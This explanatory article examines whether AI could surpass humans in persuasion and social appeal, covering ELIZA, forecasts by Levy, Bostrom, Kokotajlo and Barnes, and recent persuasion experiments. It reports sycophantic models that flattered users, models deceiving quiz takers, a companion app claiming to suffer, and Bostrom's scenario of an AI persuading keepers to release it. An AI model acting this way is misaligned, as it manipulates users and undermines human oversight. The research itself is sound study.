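# Could AI Come to Dominate Humans in Persuasion and Social Life? The Argument and Its Critics

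## The claim and the steps it depends on

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Companies build them on large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Most users turn to chatbots for work, study or information. Some use them as AI companions, for friendship, emotional support or romance. Political campaigns have begun to use the same technology to persuade people.

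Some writers expect AI to become more persuasive than humans and better company. The strongest version of the claim is that within a few decades people will hardly be able to compete with AI for one another's belief, affection or attention. Such near-total dominance would mean that AI systems sway or attract nearly everyone, on nearly every occasion, more than other humans do.

Hardly anyone asserts all of this at once. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* (2025) that AIs will make better friends and partners than humans and may become most people's social connections, but he expected people to find this fulfilling. Beth Barnes, who works on AI safety, worried in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) about ideologies that spread too well, and thought the danger smaller than that of AI systems seeking power for themselves.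 The strong claim comes from putting such views together, and it needs five things to be true:

1. AI systems can exceed humans at persuasion and at being good company.
2. People will choose them while knowing that they are machines.
3. Nearly everyone will do so, and not only a minority.
4. This will happen within decades.
5. It will cost humans their influence over their own future.

Someone who gives each of these steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole list about a 33% chance. This calculation slightly understates the chance of the last step, because humans could lose influence even without near-total AI dominance. For example, a small share of voters can decide a close election.

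### Where the argument can break

Doubts about ability mostly concern persuasion. *I'm interviewing the author of Not Born Yesterday* summarises the view of the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that people are good at telling whom to trust and seldom accept what they do not already think. He argues that if listeners had generally lost by listening, they would have evolved to stop. A reply to that summary objects that a false belief need not harm the person who holds it, so the argument may show only that people resist false beliefs that harm them. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford objects to the word "superhuman". He holds that the models cite evidence and make arguments as anyone would, and that what is new is how many conversations they can hold.

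Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, so AI's ability now looks hard to deny outright for written chat. If superhuman persuasion means changing beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions, this result comes close to it, at least between strangers communicating by text. Barnes set a far higher bar for what she called highly competent persuasion, and one can accept the 2026 result without believing that AI could meet it. In her test, a person would be warned that they will talk to an AI avatar that may lie and show them fake videos. They would talk to it for as long as they liked, and half the time they would come away trusting it above their other sources for at least the next few days.

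Even if AI does surpass people, they may still turn it down once they know what it is. A commenter on Barnett's essay observed that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has no social status. Others in that discussion raised authenticity, which means that the other party in a relationship really has the feelings and commitments they show. One compared an AI friend to a psychopath who behaves flawlessly, since learning what produces the behaviour would spoil either friendship. The Tyee's *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me* (2026) makes the more practical point that people find it rewarding to give care as well as to receive it. A partner with no needs offers little chance to give it. Much of this dispute is about the size of the human premium, or how much less appealing than an AI a person can be and still be preferred for being human.

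Many people could be willing to use AI companions without nearly everyone doing so. *Can AI partners make human ones pale in comparison* argues that they can, at least in conversation, but expects AI to fully replace human partners only for some people. Its scenarios range from most people finding human conversation spoiled to AI partners proving a fad, like Tamagotchi toys. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, a defender of AI friendship compared the shallower kind to addictive drugs and video games, which plenty of people avoid on purpose. But he concluded that those people would ask for AI friends with real independence and that companies would try to supply them, a conclusion critics may not like. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), some people who already have AI partners worried that others would come to favour AI partners because they are convenient and always available.

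A person could accept everything else on the list and still think the change will take two centuries. Forecasters differ by decades on the date. Public feeling can hold back a technology that works, and one of Barnett's commenters expected AI to meet the kind of disgust that made nuclear power unacceptable to many people.

The remaining part of the claim is that humans would lose influence, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues this most fully. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. AI systems that can create, select and pass on culture weaken that check. If AI companions also take over as advisers, partners and therapists, humans would become "far less able to steer the evolution of culture", although the paper allows that this is not obviously bad in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on how people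 use chatbots in practice, describes an earlier stage, in which teams of humans and AI assistants could outcompete humans working alone, even where the teams' output fits human values less well.

People might be fond of AI, and often persuaded by it, and still keep control. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning before a conversation in which a model tried to change people's views, and found that it gave some protection. Hackenburg and colleagues identify other limits: an AI can persuade only the people it can reach, and limited attention and settled opinions have always made it hard to change the views of whole populations.

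### Persuasion and social appeal

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does. Social appeal is how much people want someone's company, friendship or love. A barrister can convince jurors who would not want her as a friend, and most people have a friend whose political opinions they ignore. Evidence that AI wins arguments is therefore no evidence that people will love it, and the reverse holds too.

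Social appeal could still make an AI more persuasive. Barnes thought that the main limit on persuasion was time spent with the person. Advertisers get seconds and canvassers get minutes, while a husband or wife gets years. She sketched a "companion bot" that needs no special rhetorical skill but has a personality tailored to one user, who can talk to it as much as they want. In her scenario, half of users have formed an emotional bond with the bot after some months, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, except that somebody else can choose the bot's opinions.

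The same route appears in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks statements about AI risk into chains of cause and effect. In one chain, a user comes to trust an AI, and the AI or the company behind it uses that trust to steer the user's choices. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) extends the idea to networks of acquaintances. As AI companions make up more of people's relationships, humans influence one another less, and even someone without an AI companion is affected by their friends' companions.

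Some evidence suggests that the appeal can build on itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model to either seek or avoid a relationship with the user. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 percentage points. However, an intention reported on a questionnaire is weak evidence that people's lives will change.

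Researchers have tested the link from affection to influence much less than they have tested either one alone. Barnes admitted that it is hard to get data on how much friends and partners shape opinions. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. This favours humans for now, since most of those trusted persuaders are human, but it would favour AI if AI companions came to fill that role.

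### How training on ratings rewards being liked

Developers can build a charming AI without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

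Human taste usually enters training through comparisons. People pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their picks so that it can score millions of answers without them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this can go wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.) If raters lean towards answers that accept what the user has said, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Training then makes the AI system more sycophantic whenever flattering answers are more common among its high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, suppose that 30 of the 100 answers a system might give are flattering, but 6 of the 10 highest-scoring ones are. Training the system to favour those ten moves its rate of flattery from 30% towards 60%.

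Something like this happened in April 2025. OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o using an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

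How much people prefer agreeable answers depends on who is rating and what the user has said, and training on those preferences is only one source of flattery in chatbots. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. In a set from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in a set from annotators in five countries. It was often widest where the user was right and the answer should have agreed. When users made unsound claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators in the five-country set leaned slightly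 the other way. The study also found other sources of pressure to agree, such as automated judges told to value supportiveness and user profiles that a chatbot reads before it answers.

Ratings reward social appeal more directly than persuasion. A system that agrees with everything its users say doesn't change their minds, though it may make some of them more certain of their views. It can also gain their goodwill, which someone could later use. Raters also judge one answer or one conversation at a time, and behaviour that pleases a person in a short exchange may annoy them after several years.

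### How researchers measure the effects

Most persuasion experiments use an attitude scale. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. A move from 40 to 52 is a shift of 12 percentage points. The published figures are averages, so a 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

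People's attitudes also shift between two ratings for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Researchers deal with this by running randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike on average. In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, some participants met an AI persuader, some met a human one, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Each persuader's effect is the shift in its group's attitudes minus the shift in the control group's.

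Results can depend on when researchers measure persuasion and whether they measure opinions or actions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions because a treatment that changes one does not always change the other.

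The remaining choice is whether participants know that they are dealing with an AI. Some experiments hide this or leave it unsaid, and others disclose it with a label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between those labeled as written by an AI, those labeled as written by a human expert and those with no label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found a similar result for live conversations with 1,500 British adults, whose opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The effect fell to 6.3 points only when the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's purpose and instructions. But 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one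 without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so the study did not test what happens when people don't know.

To get around that problem, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, misled some participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI. German students read personal answers from a supposed partner, some written by people and some by an AI. They then rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each pair overlapping more than the last. Closeness averaged 4.17 when the students believed their partner was human and 3.72 when they believed it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. The AI label therefore does seem to reduce closeness, at least among students and over a quarter of an hour, even though it has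 almost no effect on how persuasive an argument is.

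## Early forecasts and early doubts, 1966 to 2022

People confided in chatbots decades before chatbots could converse fluently. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that exchanged typed messages in English with its user. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended it as a chatbot, but people remember it as the first one. ELIZA's best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, in which the client does most of the talking.

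### How ELIZA worked and why it alarmed its author

Weizenbaum (1966) explained in detail how his program ELIZA worked because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it. The program uses a script of keywords, each with templates for splitting up a sentence and recipes for building a reply. For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe then puts the third part into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you" without using the meaning of "hate".

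The program has a few more tricks to keep the conversation going. It ranks some keywords above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and the higher-ranking "everybody" leads to the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" often mean someone specific. The program uses every recipe for a template before repeating one. It also stores some remarks containing the word "my" and can return to one when a later sentence has no keyword. If it has none stored, it prints something like "Please go on". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

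Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum thought that users similarly credited the program with knowledge and insight it lacked, which protected their sense that someone was listening.

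Weizenbaum expected users to make excuses for ELIZA's odd replies until the excuses piled up or contradicted one another, at which point the illusion might collapse. Even so, he reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also imagined a better program that would model the user's beliefs and spot contradictions in them, and he predicted that conversations with it would often turn into arguments. Sixty years later, developers have more trouble with chatbots that agree too readily than with ones that argue.

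Weizenbaum was most disturbed that people became attached to the program without being deceived by it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he concluded that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

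The secretary's request is weak evidence for that conclusion, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't mistake the diary for a friend. The historical record is also thin. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), by David Berry of the Eliza Archaeology project, compares several versions of the famous sample conversation and finds signs that someone tidied it up before publication. The user hopes to get along better with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published one. Berry could not identify the user or establish whether she was the secretary, as later writers often assume.

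Asia Times quotes Weizenbaum as being shocked that a number of psychiatrists believed DOCTOR could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. His friend Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, saw promise in ELIZA. According to 99% Invisible, Colby had worked in a large state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. Without a program, those patients would usually have had no one.

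Weizenbaum's objection would have stood even if the program had worked well. *The Limits of Computation* explains that he believed computers should not make psychiatric judgements, even if they sometimes reached the correct ones. He also thought that conversation could change both parties, but that a program's pretence of sympathy made it alienating instead. This is an early form of the argument from authenticity.

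### Supernormal stimuli

ELIZA's users responded to slight signs of a listener. Biologists had already found that animals respond to slight signs of a parent or an egg, and that exaggerating the signs can strengthen the response. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. When he showed chicks a series of models and counted their pecks, a thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. He also described oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, trying to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of their own. The rod and the giant egg are supernormal stimuli, artificial objects that trigger an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing.

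The usual explanation is that natural selection tied the response to a few simple features, which were enough in the wild. Oystercatchers never encountered enormous eggs there, so a preference for bigger eggs did no harm and never acquired an upper limit.

Later writers applied the idea to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used it in a 2007 essay to explain the appeal of sweets and video games. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), he objected that artificial partners designed to suit their owners would remove some of the complexity from human life. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett's book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) covered junk food, pornography and television. The argument extends easily to AI companions. People evolved to enjoy attention from others who had limited time and patience. A machine can offer as much attention as anyone wants, and our enjoyment of it may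 have no natural stopping point.

One difficulty is that gull chicks become more selective with experience. In the 1960s the American zoologist Jack Hailman found that newly hatched laughing gull chicks pecked at crude models, while older chicks, which had been fed by a parent, preferred models that looked more like a real one. If people are similar, adults who have had good friendships may be harder to satisfy with an imitation than children who meet AI companions early. Humans can also recognise a supernormal stimulus and decide to avoid it, as Barrett emphasised. Many people do this with junk food, though many others don't.

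### Levy's forecast and Turkle's reply

David Levy, a British AI researcher, made the best-known early forecast about artificial partners. *Mass Movement to Mechanical Mates?* (2007) quotes his prediction that Massachusetts would be the first place to legalise marriage with robots, around 2050. Massachusetts had become the first American state to allow same-sex marriage in 2004.

In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), Levy started from psychologists' findings on why people fall in love. We tend to fall for people who resemble us, are often nearby, have qualities we admire and show that they like us. He thought engineers could build each of these into a robot. He also cited people's love for their pets as evidence that strong affection does not need a human object. According to Computerworld's *Researcher*, his technical forecast was that robots would hold intelligent conversations, display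 emotions and respond to ours. He expected sex with robots to seem geeky until a magazine such as Cosmopolitan ran an enthusiastic first-person story, after which many people would want to try it.

When asked whether a person who wanted to marry a robot must be deluded, he asked in Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot* whether a lonely and miserable person would not be better off with a robot that claimed to love them and acted as if it did. This is the same argument as the one from Colby's hospital, and it covers only people who have nobody. Scientific American's *Humans Marrying Robots?* likewise describes his basic idea as concerning people who cannot form emotional or sexual connections with others. His argument about the causes of love goes further, because if a robot can have every quality that makes a person lovable, people with plenty of human admirers might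 fall for it too.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, replied to Levy in *Alone Together* (2011). She had spent years watching children and old people with robotic toys and pets, including Furby, a furry talking toy, and Paro, a robotic seal made to comfort the elderly. She objected that a robot's affection is a performance with no experience behind it. She argued that a machine has had no childhood and does not expect to die, so it cannot understand someone who talks about either. She also described how people lower their standards, first accepting a robot because it is better than nothing and later coming to think it better than a person, who may disappoint them. In her view, Levy's book welcomed this retreat from the difficulty of human relationships.

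Turkle's fieldwork also weakens the objection that a machine gives people nobody to look after. The toys she studied prompted people to care for them, and people became attached by doing so. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes mentions something similar among users of Replika, a companion app launched in 2017. Some advised others to shut the app down properly when they weren't using it, because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone.

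Levy and Turkle disagreed less about the forecast than it seems. Turkle also found people ready to consider robots as friends and even as romantic partners. She and Levy disagreed mainly about whether those people would be better off.

### Persuasion as a source of power

A separate group of writers came to the subject through the dangers of advanced AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers", abilities that would give an AI great strategic advantages if it were good enough at them: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technological research, making money and social manipulation. An AI with the last of these could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into letting it out of confinement and persuade governments to adopt its plans. Bostrom was mostly thinking of systems that surpass humans in general ability, which left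 open whether AI persuasion could change society while AI was still weak in other ways.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that it could. He described several kinds of tool, including software that tests which messages work, algorithms that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that would tell a human what to say next. Some already existed in weak forms, and he thought all of them had plenty of room to improve. A human persuader might try a complicated approach on a few people and never learn whether it worked, while a system with records of millions of conversations could find the version that works on a particular kind of person.

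Kokotajlo suggested that even a tool that made an ideology's ideas spread 10% faster would matter a great deal. If the advantage applied each time people passed an idea on, after ten rounds the ideology would have about 2.6 times as many believers as it would without the tool. He expected such tools to leave the world with fewer, stronger ideologies. He considered the possibility that better arguments on all sides would help the truth win, but thought the internet's record was evidence against it.

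Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and better defences, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

A year later Barnes made the forecast more precise. She identified personalised interaction time as the bottleneck in persuasion, which AI could remove by giving every person a tireless individual persuader. Persuasion had a poor record until then. Only about 5% of Americans had switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda studies she looked at mostly found effects of one or two percentage points of the vote. (She also mentioned the evolutionary case for human wariness, which Mercier had already made.) But many of the people in those studies had seen only a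 few minutes of material a week, so the small effects don't rule out large ones from years of contact, although they don't show that large effects would follow either.

She defined three forms of persuasive AI. A companion bot would have the influence of an opinionated partner. Highly competent persuasion would win people's trust even after a warning. The assistant bot, the least exotic of the three, would need no charm or rhetoric. It would give correct answers on everyday matters that users can check, such as train times and recipes, so they would come to trust it on matters they can't. It would meet her definition if it had a 50% chance of making a given person expect better advice from it than from friends and let it filter most of their information.

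Barnes gave a 30% chance each to the assistant bot and the companion bot, and 15% to highly competent persuasion, figures she called "very made-up". Each figure is the chance that the capability would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods. Someone sure that superhuman persuasion was coming could still give a low number if they expected AI that could plan and seek power to arrive at about the same time.

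She thought persuasion might come first mainly because it is easy to practise. A conversation takes minutes, and developers can ask the person afterwards what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Planning over months offers far fewer chances to learn. But data on lasting changes in what people believe or do is much harder to collect.

One commenter thought Barnes focused too much on exotic chatbots. In the commenter's own scenario, AI would make censorship a hundred times cheaper and double the effect of each hour of propaganda by 2026, without any charming AI characters.

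### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Barnes also described what the world might look like after five years, a period that is now almost over. In her pessimistic scenario, nearly all teenagers had tried a romantic chatbot and 30% of young single people used one regularly. In her optimistic scenario, perhaps 5% of the population used them, with some embarrassment. The charity Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. That is closer to the pessimistic scenario, but the survey included companions that were not romantic. The 72% also includes teenagers who tried one only once, so it can't be compared with the 30% figure for regular use.

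Her prediction about fluency has held up better. She expected that within five to ten years it would be hard to tell that a chatbot wasn't human without deliberately probing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then pick the human. Although the judges were trying to tell the two apart, mostly through small talk, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. They picked ELIZA, included for comparison, 23% of the time.

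Barnes also correctly warned that training on naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuader. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a clear example.

The forecasts about persuasion are harder to score. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beat professional canvassers in text conversations would probably have surprised many readers in 2021. The AI's effects faded over the following months, which fits Kokotajlo's expectation of modest change. The commenter's prediction about propaganda has no measured starting point, so nobody can say whether propaganda's effect has doubled. Barnes's probabilities concern when highly competent persuasion will arrive relative to AI that can do most of a chief executive's job, and neither has clearly arrived. Testing whether a companion bot meets her definition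 would require a trial lasting months, with a comparison group and repeated measurements of people's opinions.

Levy's deadline is still 24 years away, and no jurisdiction is known to have legalised marriage with a robot. *Humans Marrying Robots?* (Berenson, 2016) reported in December 2016 that he had repeated the deadline at a conference in London. His prediction of machines that converse well and appear to have feelings came true early, but mostly in software. He expected affection to follow once robots looked and moved like people, but some users have instead become attached to text on a phone.

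## AI against human persuaders, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. There was little evidence either way at the time. A few years earlier, IBM had built a program that held formal debates, but it could not match professional debaters. Most later research had compared short texts by language models with short texts by people, and had not tested conversation.

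*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports one of the first live contests. In it, 820 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, they had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than people who debated a human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a human debater succeeded half the time, GPT-4 with this information would succeed just under 65% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was so small that luck alone would produce one at least as large about 31% of the time. The version published in 2025 had 900 participants and an almost identical figure of 81.2%, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).

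### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders based on results, because people who gain nothing by winning an argument may not try very hard. They recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The rest chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, knowing only that their partner might be a person or an AI. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

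When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. Claude's advantage was largest when it argued for wrong answers. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Honest advice raised accuracy to 82.4% when it came from Claude and 78.0% when it came from a human. Deceptive advice from Claude lowered accuracy to 55.1%, about twice the drop that human deception caused.

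The human persuaders were weaker competition than their bonuses would suggest. They typed an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. The result also depended on the model. When the researchers repeated the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, DeepSeek had no significant overall advantage over humans, though it was still better at misleading people. This second experiment included no human persuaders, so the comparison uses those from the first. The paper was originally called *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, but its title now begins with "When".

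Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly one point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Almost all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false answers, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Confidently rejecting a human persuader's false answer made no significant difference. This exploratory analysis covered a single short session, but it suggests that people can learn to discount an AI that misleads them, at least when they know enough to notice.

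Liu and colleagues examined Claude's language to try to explain its advantage. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used such words more often were more successful. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and persuaded fewer people, so confident language can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the average showed no advantage

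Later in 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no clear overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be a lead of 0.6 points, or about 3 points at the upper end of the interval.

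The review's near-zero average doesn't contradict the quiz result. The quiz and Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment were both among its seven studies, and results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average can combine contests that AI won with contests that it lost or drew. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single text and had no conversation. Five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. The review therefore covers a mixture of old and newer models, often with no chance to reply to anyone, whereas Liu and colleagues' experiment tested one newer model in live chat against crowd workers.

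The review's data don't establish that conversation or newer models made the difference. Neither factor was significant when Hölbling and colleagues tested each separately. When they analyzed all the factors together, conversation came out well ahead of single messages, but so did GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warned that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 results may be fitting noise.

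### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides better evidence on the value of conversation. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 52%. The experiments had no human persuaders. The researchers wanted to know what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others, and so how far AI persuasion might improve.

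The researchers first looked at scale, meaning the amount of computing power used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. A tenfold increase is expensive, and later training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were equal in scale. That gap is larger than the 3.2 points their trend line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. They found no reliable link between scale and persuasion among the commercial models, which companies had trained further in different and undisclosed ways.

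The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive on average. A small Llama model from Meta went from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without a large budget could therefore match the persuasiveness of a leading company's model from the year before. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to offer much choice. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations produced no significant gain.

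Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given the results of the GPT-4 debate study. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Across all methods, the benefit averaged 0.4 points and never exceeded one. The debate study had spread 820 people over several groups, so its estimate was much less precise. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a personalised system can do everything a generic one can, and more. It suggests that the useful question is which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much. None of these experiments tested what a chatbot could do with years of someone's private conversations, which is closer to what Barnes had in mind for her companion bot.

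Instructions made a larger difference. The researchers told models to use one of eight strategies, or gave them only a basic instruction to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judgement and invites people to talk about their own experiences.

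The methods that worked all led models to make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

The claims became less accurate as their number increased. Automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when the researchers told it to use information and 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

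Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in ten minutes may run out of accurate ones.

### Tournament winners, champion debaters and canvassers

If dense information is what persuades people, AI should beat even the best humans, since no human can produce facts as quickly. Kobi Hackenburg, a co-leader of the levers project, later tested this with colleagues in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, which included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version adds a follow-up from September.

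The first three experiments measured how far participants' opinions moved during a typed conversation of about 14 minutes on one of ten British policy proposals. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to argue using information.

The human side got more help than in any earlier contest. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round, three-week tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people. They invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research.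 The best performers in each expert group won up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
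| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill and preparation helped. The debaters changed opinions by nearly twice as much as the ordinary crowd workers, which suggests that contests against crowd workers exaggerate AI's advantage over experts. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did slightly worse than the amateurs who had won the tournament, perhaps because canvassing experience does not transfer well to typing.

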